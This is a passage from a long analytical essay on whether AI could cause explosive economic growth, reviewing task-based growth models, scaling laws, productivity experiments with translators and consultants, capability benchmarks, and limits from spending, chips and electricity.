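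If past trends continue, growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. That income gain was 19% in the January version, so its exact size is unsettled, but growth accelerates slowly in both versions. If machines improve at the computer industry's pace, growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Newer simulations by Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, put growth in 2040 higher, at 13%.

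The fast case has limited value as a forecast because growth is already above 4% when the simulation starts in 2020, while actual growth has been about half that. It does show that a growth explosion can take decades to build up even when machines improve very quickly.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strongly it feeds on itself. Let Φ be the percentage rise in income per person that eventually follows when total output rises by 1% and pays for more research and automation. If Φ is below one and population grows at rate n, long-run growth in income per person is

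g = Φ·n / (1 − Φ)

Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 0.95 when past trends continue. With population growth of 1% a year, income would eventually grow by 19% a year, but the economy would take well over a century to get near that rate. With a Φ of 0.90, the long-run rate would be 9%. There is no steady rate if Φ is above one, as in the fast case, where it is about 2.

They also give an approximation for Φ based on the elasticity and the rate at which firms automate tasks. With Davidson's elasticity of two thirds and everything else unchanged, Φ is about 1.9, almost as high as in the fast case. But this combination fits the past badly. If tasks were such good substitutes and firms had automated them as quickly as ChatGPT estimates, productivity should have grown much faster than it did. All other sources of productivity growth would have had to shrink by more than 2% a year to offset this. Anyone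 who prefers the higher elasticity therefore has to argue that firms automated fewer tasks, or that AI will change how tasks combine.

Estimates of how easily capital can replace labour support an elasticity of substitution between tasks below one. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of earlier research that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and individual studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to cheap capital by automating more. All these estimates come from an economy in which people still did a large part of the work.

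### Putting a price on compute

Jones and Tonetti treat AI as one kind of machine among many. *AI and Scale* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, gives compute its own role in a task-based model. The paper uses scaling laws to estimate the cost of training and running a computer vision system for a task. A large firm can spread the cost of training over more work, so it automates sooner. As compute gets cheaper in the model, computer vision spreads to 23% of firms by 2035, and these firms account for 60% of employment.

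In this model, the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour starts above one, when AI is a good replacement for the work it takes over. It falls below one as automation spreads and the remaining human work becomes harder to replace. Labour's share of income falls at first and then recovers. This supports Golub's objection to the fixed elasticity in GATE, although the projection covers only one type of AI.

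### When compute can do every job

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens if AI can eventually do all work. Compute grows without limit, at a pace he takes as given. The amount of each kind of work is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the number of people doing it, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one person. AI can replace people in every kind of work once α is finite everywhere, though for some work it may still cost too much.

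Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can keep growing only when the amount of that work grows too or its value rises without limit. Energy production, food production and scientific research are likely examples. Other work, such as live music or handmade furniture, is supplementary. People may value it, but the economy could keep growing with a fixed amount of it. As compute becomes abundant, AI ends up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not do enough of it. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

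If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

Y = A·(Q + H)

Q is now the economy's total compute, H is the compute it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output that one unit of compute produces. People and computers can each do the other's work, so a shortage of one no longer limits what the other can produce. Output grows at the same rate as compute, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

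Wages don't fall to zero, because compute is still scarce. A worker earns as much as the compute needed to replace them could produce elsewhere. If that compute could otherwise produce $50,000 worth of goods a year, the worker earns $50,000 a year. Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, since workers could keep producing things the old way. The argument fails if AI also competes with workers for land or energy.

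His long run may be years away. He puts the economy's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, based on an estimate from 2023, and the human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If AI needed as much compute as a brain to do a person's job, replacing 3.6 billion workers would take 36,000 times that capacity at the lower brain estimate and 3.6 million times at the higher one. Compute that doubled every year would take 15 to 22 years to reach those levels. More efficient AI would shorten that time. In this formula, even rapid growth in compute adds little to output until compute is large compared with H.

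The path to full automation depends on whether compute or algorithms are scarce. If AI can do a job before there is enough compute to make it worthwhile, automation is gradual and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful but a job requires a better algorithm, firms automate the job as soon as someone finds that algorithm, and pay in that job can drop suddenly.

Restrepo also considers AI that does scientific research. If each advance makes the next one harder by an amount β, output grows at

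g(Y) = g(Q) × (1 + 1/β)

With a β of 3 and compute growth of 30% a year, output grows by 40% a year. Restrepo stresses that growth is fast but does not accelerate without limit. That conclusion depends on setting compute growth outside the model. If a fixed share of output were spent on more compute, growth would keep accelerating, as it does in Davidson's model, for as long as the economy could turn extra output into chips and power.

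The other strong assumption is that enough compute can make up for any difference between AI and people. Restrepo applies this even to therapy and nursing. For physical work, he treats Q as a bundle of compute and energy and assumes AI will have the machines it needs. Doubling the number of chips would not double output if robots or copper were scarce.

### Looking for a singularity in the data

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, tested whether the economy was already heading for explosive growth, using a model in which information technology improves quickly and can replace labour. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical run: the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25.

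An elasticity of substitution between information capital and labor above one removes the ceiling on output, because enough information capital can make up for a fixed number of workers. Growth accelerates even though technology improves at a constant rate, and capital's share of income rises. Nordhaus considered this elasticity the key to whether a singularity would happen.

Nordhaus derived six predictions and compared them with economic data, which contradicted four of them. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about his paper, gives the example of productivity growth, which should have been speeding up but was slowing down. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was unlikely before 2100.

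Newer data are more mixed. According to Jones and Tonetti, capital's share of income in US private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, and Nordhaus's model predicts a rising share. But the share of income that goes to computers has fallen, so information technology cannot explain the rise in any simple way.

Tests of this kind may also give very little warning. Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures: one in which machines eventually do every task, one in which people always keep 3% of tasks, and one in which the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If past trends continue, growth follows almost the same path in all three for 75 years, although it eventually explodes in the first and falls to a very low rate in the second. An economist in 2040 could not tell from the national accounts which future was coming. Nordhaus's results are good evidence that information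 technology had not begun to transform growth when he wrote, but weak evidence about AI that can take over work computers could never do before.

### What if the bottlenecks can be automated too?

Several writers reply that a task holds back growth only until AI can do it. Jones and Tonetti count Erdil and Besiroglu, in their review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), among those who think explosive growth is possible if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti agree that this could happen, but disagree with the optimists about how long the last tasks will take to automate.

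Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that their model spreads new ideas over all tasks in a fixed pattern, while real companies can aim research at the bottlenecks. The incentive to do so grows with automation. In the earlier example with an elasticity of one half, if AI does half of the economy's work without limit, nearly all spending goes to the other half. Anyone who could automate that half would have a far larger market than before. But a large market doesn't make a task easy to automate. Health care has taken up a growing share of spending for decades and still employs a great many people.

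Coey also suggests adding digital workers that companies could create by investing in AI, and letting AI help people with the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by only 0.5% a year at their own tasks. If AI assistance made people twice as productive in the remaining work, the ceiling on output would double at any elasticity, so AI could ease a bottleneck long before it could automate the tasks that cause it.

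Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) goes further and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people around 2030 at whichever tasks growth requires, including physical ones, and thinks the elasticity will stop mattering once people are no longer the bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti's historical data end between 2017 and 2023, so they include little evidence of AI systems that can learn many kinds of work at once.

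Suppose output grows by 30% a year for ten years, or nearly 14-fold, while AI can do unlimited amounts of its tasks and people get no better at theirs. The table shows how much automation such a forecast needs, by giving the largest share of today's work that could still depend on people at the end of the decade. For simplicity, the last column leaves out ordinary capital.

| Elasticity between tasks | Remaining tasks get no extra workers | All displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
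|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 27% |
| 2/3 | 27% | 42% |

With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, a decade of growth this fast requires AI to take over practically all work if workers can't change jobs. If they can, humans could still do about 16% of today's work, but more than four fifths of the workforce would have to change jobs within those ten years and be good at the new ones. A second decade of equally fast growth would require the human share to fall from 16% to below 3%.

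Moravec observed that machines often struggle with what people find easy, so the last tasks to be automated may include calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing both for decades. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the early driverless desert races. But cars had to be safe on public roads, and a robot in a closed factory may not face such a long delay.

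The reply also holds only if the new bottlenecks are looser than the old ones. Bayesian Investor expects limits such as energy to replace human labour as the main constraint. The elasticity would still matter even then, because plentiful AI workers would need electricity, materials and machines. For growth to reach 30%, AI would have to learn almost all of the work, and the supply of these other inputs would have to grow nearly as fast as output unless AI found ways to use much less of them.

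## Does more compute predict more useful work?

Fast growth in Davidson's model and in GATE depends on AI learning to do nearly all human work, and both models assume that more compute will lead to this. Acemoglu questioned that assumption in a 2024 Goldman Sachs interview for a report on AI investment. According to MacroBusiness' *AI bear case* (2024), he said that many people in the industry seemed to believe that twice as much data and compute "will double the capability of AI models". He objected that it is unclear what doubling compute would mean for usefulness. For example, one contract summary can be more accurate than another, but nobody can say when it is twice as good.

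Acemoglu is right that compute doesn't measure usefulness, but the scaling laws are a much weaker claim than the belief he was attacking. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, doubling compute cuts a model's prediction error by about 3%. To predict economic output from that, a forecaster also has to show that lower error leads to better test scores and that better scores lead to more work done.

In the same interview, Acemoglu doubted that a language model could pose questions, develop solutions and test them as people do. That doubt now looks wrong, since AI has produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. But a proof is either valid or not, so mathematics is what Acemoglu calls an easy-to-learn task. Progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how quickly AI will learn to calm an angry customer.

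### From compute to prediction error

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several loss figures that Pachocki gave for OpenAI's models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model that began producing the mathematical results had about 0.76. If OpenAI measures loss per token with natural logarithms, as Kaplan and colleagues did, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%.

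Nobody could have predicted the mathematical abilities from those numbers. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Even with a perfect forecast of loss, an economist would therefore not know which tasks AI could do.

Loss has also fallen unevenly. It barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, then dropped quickly in 2026. The sevenfold acceleration that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated could be anywhere from fourfold to tenfold, depending on the method used to fit the trend. That range comes from Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

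LessWrong commenter gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, the company fixed the problem, then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute within a few months. If that is right, the long-run average is a better guide than the recent pace. Loss fell by 0.23 in roughly four years, or a little under 0.06 a year, compared with 0.156 since the break.

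The break could also be partly a measurement error. OpenAI used a small sample of text, and it changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, which can shift the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that such an artefact explains the curve's shape, though the blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, according to Techkoll, which makes it less likely that the break is only an artefact. But the acceleration is less clear for Anthropic, and the two companies used different data.

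All of these curves show loss by date. Neither company's curve shows how much compute went into each model, so outsiders cannot use them to check whether the scaling law still holds.

### From prediction error to test scores

Epoch AI combines many AI tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 a year later. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, about six points more than that pace would have produced.

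These scores and pretraining loss have often moved at different times. OpenAI's scores rose quickly while its loss was nearly flat. Kaplan attributes large gains of this kind to reinforcement learning, which raised Anthropic's test scores with almost no change in loss. When loss began to fall much faster in 2026, METR saw no matching change in the trend of the ECI or of its own capability index.

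METR researchers have suggested a related explanation for the later mismatch. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but the tests let it write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. A model can score better on the tests by making better use of this reasoning, without predicting each token any better. According to Techkoll, METR published this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

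In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) tried to measure how much progress happens without a fall in loss, using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among those trained to reason, ECI scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code or on web pages. Ivanov doesn't know whether it also holds for the leading companies' private models.

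Much of that progress still needs compute for reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning. But an economist who forecasts capability from pretraining loss alone would miss about half of the improvement, at least in these models.

Reinforcement learning also helps most where developers apply it. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. The exception was the measure based on WeirdML V2, a test in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for these conditions. AI's progress at work in hospitals or on building sites may lag for the same reason, even if average scores rise quickly.

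### Longer tasks and reliable success

The length of the software tasks that AI can finish is easier to interpret than an ECI score. METR estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about four minutes. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the same success rate on tasks that take people fourteen and a half hours. Task length therefore doubled about every four and a half months.

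In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. In an outside check of the older trend, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The time horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, and outsiders don't have the data to check.

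Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether multiplying a task's length by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An economist who treats every doubling of task length as the same amount of progress would overstate early gains relative to later ones.

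A success rate of 50% is also too low for most employers. METR estimated that the task length at which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds 80% of the time was about an hour, compared with 37 seconds for GPT-4. The length at 50% success has grown even faster, from six or seven times the 80% length for GPT-4 to about fourteen times for Opus 4.6.

Reliability matters even more when a job has several steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and any failure ruins the result, the job succeeds about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A modest improvement in a test score can therefore make an AI system far more useful, or make no difference if the system is still too unreliable to work unsupervised.

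A passing test score may exaggerate how much work is finished. METR's *Notes* include a study of software fixes that AI agents wrote for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. About half of the fixes that passed its automated tests would not have been good enough for the people who maintain the software. If that share stays at a half, the scores overstate how useful AI is but not how fast it improves, whereas if the share rises as tasks get longer, useful work will grow more slowly than the scores.

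Counting finished work has similar problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that this makes individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive, a large gain but much smaller than the increase in code.

### Translators with bigger models

Merali (2024) tested the link between compute and work directly in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruiting 300 professional translators who work from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text unaided and then five more, either with one of thirteen AI models or without any. Three experienced translators graded the translations out of seven, and participants earned a bonus for a grade of six or higher.

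Translators without AI took ten minutes per text on average, and those using one of the models took just under seven. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute cut the time by 12.3% and raised grades by 0.25 points and earnings per minute by 16.1%. The time saving is closer to 9% when Merali fits the logarithm of time, which gives very slow translators less influence.

This partly answers Acemoglu. Each tenfold increase in the compute behind a model makes translators 12.3% faster, so doubling the compute makes them about 3.7% faster. Forecasters can use that number, although it is far less than a doubling of translators' speed.

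Translators who were slow when working unaided saved 21.1% of their time for each tenfold increase in compute, while fast ones saved 4.9%. The texts were short, and the largest model used only a little over 100 times as much compute as the smallest.

### Consultants, analysts and managers

Merali's second experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), covered more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They completed tasks such as revising an investment report or analysing a statistical test, which took about 26 minutes on average. Thirteen models took part again, and a high grade doubled a participant's pay. The effect of compute was weaker than among translators:

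| Effect of ten times the training compute | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 12.3% less | About 6% less, but could be chance |
| Quality of the person's work with AI | 0.25 points higher | No clear change |
| Earnings per minute, with bonuses | $0.19 higher | About $0.22 higher, but could be chance |
| Quality of AI's work alone | Not measured | 0.51 points higher |

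The 95% confidence interval for the change in time runs from a 16% decrease to a 6% increase. Data analysts and managers were about 9% faster with each tenfold increase in compute, and consultants were slightly slower, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

Merali got a firmer result from release dates, finding that each year of progress in AI models cut task time by about 8%. To split this between compute and algorithms, he noted that training compute had grown about sixfold a year. If each tenfold increase cuts task time by 6%, compute accounts for 4.8 percentage points of an 8.3-point annual improvement. He attributes the other 3.5 points to better algorithms. He gives the split as 56% to 44%, but 4.8 and 3.5 points work out at 58% to 42%.

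The split between compute and algorithms is very uncertain, because the range for compute is so wide that compute could explain all of the improvement or none of it. Merali also gave people who worked without AI a release date of November 2022, which treats having no AI as the same as having the first ChatGPT. The yearly trend therefore includes some of the difference between having AI and not having it. The compute estimate uses only people who had AI, so subtracting it from the yearly trend doesn't isolate the effect of algorithms.

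He found slower progress on tasks that need several steps and outside tools (4.8% a year) than on analysis and writing (10.7%). The two rates were almost the same once he adjusted for participants' backgrounds. The participants also used ordinary chatbots with few tools, so the experiment is a poor test of AI agents that can work in other programs.

Compute most clearly affected the work models did alone. Their grades on analysis and writing tasks rose by half a point with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best averaged more than 6 out of 7. People without AI averaged 3.5, while those with AI help averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used, because they improved the weak models' drafts but made the best models' work worse.

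The participants may have stopped once their answers seemed good enough, or failed to recognise when the model's work was better than their own. Either way, the return to compute depends on whether a person or AI finishes the work. In RAND's Tool World, where AI only assists people, extra compute might add speed but little quality. If firms let AI finish the work, they would get the full improvement. An economist could therefore miss most of what a better model can do by measuring only assisted workers, or exaggerate firms' current gains by measuring only the model.

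### From experiments to the national economy

Merali used both experiments to revise Acemoglu's forecast. For the first, he assumed that AI would help other workers more as models grow, in the same proportions as it helps translators. He estimated that models trained with 10³⁰ FLOP would be available by 2030 and would raise the average saving in an affected task from 27% to 61%. He then multiplied:

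0.199 × 0.612 × 0.57 = 0.069

That is 6.9% over ten years, about ten times the 0.71% in Acemoglu's 2024 draft. Most of the increase comes from dropping Acemoglu's 23% limit on the share of tasks worth automating, which has nothing to do with scaling. Dropping the limit raises the forecast by a factor of 4.3, while bigger savings raise it by a factor of 2.3. Merali dropped the limit because running the models for all the translators had cost less than a dollar. But firms also have to reorganise their work and accept responsibility for mistakes, and the experiment did not measure those costs.

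The scaling part is a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiment used around 10²⁵ FLOP, so Merali had to take a pattern seen over a 100-fold range of compute and extend it over a further 100,000-fold increase.

His second forecast is almost 20%. He starts from an 81% gain in earnings per minute with AI and assumes that task times keep falling by 8% a year. After five years, workers with AI would be 2.75 times as productive as workers without it, a gain of 175%. He puts this into the formula as if it were a cost saving:

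0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199

A cost saving cannot exceed 100%. Someone who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36% of the original time, so the saving is 64%. Anthropic instead takes the natural logarithm of 2.75, which suits large changes better and gives a gain of 1.01.

The starting figure of 81% is also too high. Merali divides the gain by the baseline for one group in his regression. In a simple comparison, people without AI earned $0.98 a minute and people with it earned $0.49 more, a gain of 50%. Even 50% overstates the time saved, because a few very fast workers can pull up average earnings per minute. Suppose two people each take 25 minutes over a $15 task. If AI lets one finish in 5 minutes while the other takes 41, average earnings per minute nearly triple, although the average time falls by only 8%. In the experiment, average time fell by about 6%, from 26.7 minutes to 25, and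 that difference could be due to chance.

| How the gain enters Merali's formula | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| 175% productivity gain, as published | 19.9% |
| The same gain as a logarithm | 11.5% |
| The same gain as a cost saving of 64% | 7.2% |
| Cost saving of 38%, starting from the 6% fall in average time | 4.3% |

With Acemoglu's 23% limit, the last figure would be 1%. All four versions leave out improvements in quality, which were substantial in this experiment, and any effect of AI on research. Merali's experiments support a forecast that rises over time, but not the figure of 20%.

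### Steady gains from multiplying compute

The experiments and the tests suggest a common pattern, in which each multiplication of compute adds roughly the same amount of capability. In its simplest form, this is

score = a + b·log₁₀(C)

where C is training compute and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. An economist can fairly describe the pattern as diminishing returns, because ten times as much compute makes each additional operation only a tenth as valuable. For example, the table takes a ten-minute translation and cuts its time by 12.3% at each step:

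| Training compute (FLOP) | Time for the translation | Saved by the latest increase | Saved per extra 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 600 seconds | – | – |
| 10²⁶ | 526 seconds | 74 seconds | 8.2 seconds |
| 10²⁷ | 461 seconds | 65 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 10²⁸ | 405 seconds | 57 seconds | 0.06 seconds |

If compute C grows by the same factor G every year, the score rises by a constant b·log₁₀(G) a year, so an AI researcher who looks at the same table by year will see steady progress. In Merali's second experiment, sixfold annual growth in compute brought a time saving of 4.8% a year. If compute only doubled each year, the saving would be 1.8% a year. If compute stopped growing, this source of progress would stop too, even though the world would be using more compute than ever.

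The next training run can still be a good investment even if returns per operation are diminishing. Training is a fixed cost, so if a run costs ten times as much and saves about the same time per task, people have to use the model for roughly ten times as many tasks to keep the return the same. That was easy when few people used AI, but it becomes harder as fewer potential users remain, unless better models also take over new kinds of work.

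### A stable trend with changing causes

The ECI has followed a fairly straight line since late 2024, and an economist could extend it for another year or two without a theory of what makes the score rise. But to predict what would happen if investment fell by half, the economist would need to know how much of the rise comes from compute, and they can't infer that from a smooth trend.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist shows that the overall ECI trend can hide differences between companies. The trend became about twice as steep in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That acceleration came from OpenAI, which held the lead for a while. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. The best score rose at a steady pace throughout because Anthropic's acceleration followed OpenAI's.

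The reason for Anthropic's acceleration is disputed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. nostalgebraist asks why the increase could not be the same boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had received a year earlier. If METR is right, progress could keep accelerating as AI gets better at research, whereas a late boost from reinforcement learning would be more likely to happen only once.

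Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI has already sped up research. He argues that this rules out the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck, though a compute shortage could still slow research later. He also leaves open how much algorithmic progress depends on ever larger training runs. In Merali's split, annual improvement would lose 4.8 of its 8.3 points if compute stopped growing. If half of the algorithmic gain also depended on growing compute, the loss would be about 6.5 points, nearly four fifths of the total.

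Merali randomly assigned people to models, so he can measure how much each model helped. But the models with more compute were often newer and had better data and training methods. Random assignment doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of compute, so his estimate of compute's effect includes theirs too.

A better experiment would give workers several sizes of model that a company had trained at the same time, with the same methods and the same kind of data. Differences in the workers' results would then be much closer to the effect of compute alone. Economists could repeat the test with each new generation of models to see whether the effect stays the same. Until someone does this, a macroeconomic model can reasonably use the past relation between compute and work for short-term forecasts, but its estimates of the effect of a sharp change in compute are much less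 reliable.

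## Can spending, chips and power keep growing?

A sharp change in compute growth is likely enough to matter. The compute used for the largest AI models has been growing much faster than the supply of chips, the income of the companies that buy them, or the world economy. This can continue for a while because AI developers can take a larger share of the chips, and cloud companies can borrow and spend a larger share of the world's income, but those shares can't rise forever.

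### How fast the inputs are growing

The table's growth rates for training runs and chips come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The rate for the installed stock comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The last two rows cover Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, and are Epoch AI's estimates from the companies' financial reports. Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in before it pays for new buildings and equipment.

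| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest language model training runs | 5 times | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training runs | 3.5 times | Recent years |
| Installed stock of AI computing power | 3 times | 2025 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | Since 2023 |
| Capital spending of five cloud companies | 1.7 times | Since 2023 |
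| Their operating cash flow | 1.23 times | Since 2023 |

The first figure is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI gives it a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year, and there is little data on the leading companies' training runs since early 2025.

Training compute has grown faster than chip sales partly because training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year. Epoch AI thinks runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, and expects the longest runs to reach that limit around 2027. If nothing else changed, training compute would then grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

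The leading developers have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year, while the world total tripled in 2025. If both companies kept outgrowing the total by that much, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the total.

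### Bigger budgets and better chips

Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms show how much each one contributes. For training runs, the budget's share is

ln(3.5) / ln(5) = 1.25 / 1.61 = 78%

The other 22% comes from cheaper computing. Longer runs count toward the budget because a company pays for every extra month on its chips.

Total spending on AI chips grows by a factor of 1.7 a year, and price-performance by a factor of 1.49. Multiplied together, these give 2.5, which matches the measured growth in computing power sold. Spending accounts for about 57% of that growth and better chips for 43%. If spending levelled off, the computing power sold each year would still grow by about half.

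### When spending meets the size of the economy

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Other counts are lower because they treat leased equipment differently. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the companies' latest plans for 2026 and gets a total of $720 billion to $740 billion. At the top of that range, spending would be 80% higher than in 2025.

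Suppose that world output is $120 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5% a year, including inflation. The four companies' spending is then 0.62% of world output in 2026, and t years later it is

0.62% × (1.80 / 1.05)^t

The table shows the first year in which spending passes each level. Fitzgerald thinks spending will probably total $1 trillion in 2027, which would be growth of only 35%, so the last column repeats the calculation at that rate.

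| Share of world output | Growth of 80% a year | Spending in that year | Growth of 35% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 2028 |
| 5% | 2030 | $7.8 trillion | 2035 |
| 10% | 2032 | $25 trillion | 2038 |

The starting point has very little effect on the dates. If world output is 10% larger than assumed, the dates in the 80% column come about two months later. Epoch AI puts all AI capital spending, including that of other companies, at nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026. Starting from that figure would make the same dates about half a year earlier.

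The world invests roughly a quarter of its output in total, so AI investment could reach 10% of output only if it displaced a great deal of other investment or if people saved far more. GATE's planner chooses about this level of AI investment in 2025. Actual companies' spending would have to keep growing at its 2026 rate until 2032 to reach the same level.

Once AI's share of world output stops rising, spending can grow only as fast as output. With real growth of 3% a year and chips improving at their present rate, purchases of computing power grow by

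1.03 × 1.49 = 1.53 times a year

An economic boom caused by AI would raise this growth rate. If world output grew by 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, and compute spending stayed a fixed share of output, purchases would grow 1.94-fold a year. Matching today's 2.5-fold growth would take economic growth of 68% a year. So 30% growth wouldn't sustain the present trend unless AI also made chips improve faster, as it does in Davidson's model.

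The chips already in use would soften the slowdown at first. Their total computing power tripled in 2025, so two thirds of it was added that year. If companies bought that same amount every year from then on and no chips wore out, the total would grow by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third.

### Power and construction

Epoch AI examined in a 2024 study whether scaling could continue through 2030, and its trends page still says that growth in compute and training costs appears set to last until then. But in its May 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI calls compute scaling unsustainable unless the world changes fundamentally soon. The spending calculation supports the newsletter's view, since a trend that takes 5% of world output by 2030 would become hard to sustain before then.

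The picture is similar for electricity. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity running the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, or 1.1 kilowatts per chip. At the same efficiency, the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide would have needed about 18 gigawatts. OpenAI's computing power per gigawatt grew by about a third each year. If efficiency improves at that rate worldwide and the stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, AI will need about 120 gigawatts by the end of 2028, including about 55 added that year. The largest AI data centres today have a capacity of close to one gigawatt, enough to power about a million American homes.

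Building a site that large takes about two years, so a developer that wants to keep raising its training budget 3.5-fold a year must order a site now for runs that cost twelve times as much as today's. It must do this before anyone has seen what the models in between can do. Having to commit this early is one reason to expect growth to slow even if money and electricity are available.

There may already be a hint of a slowdown. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Two more doublings would bring that to 6 million around the start of 2028, but Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to be more than twice the size of Colossus 2, should have only 3.7 million by then. Any site that will be larger than Hyperion by that date would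 have to be under construction now. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, so training runs don't have to shrink if the largest site grows more slowly.

### Chips and memory

Growth in chip production has slowed since 2023. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold that year and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Other suppliers are still expanding quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

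Some buyers have more money for computing than they can spend. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. When supply is this tight, part of any extra spending goes to higher prices instead of more computing.

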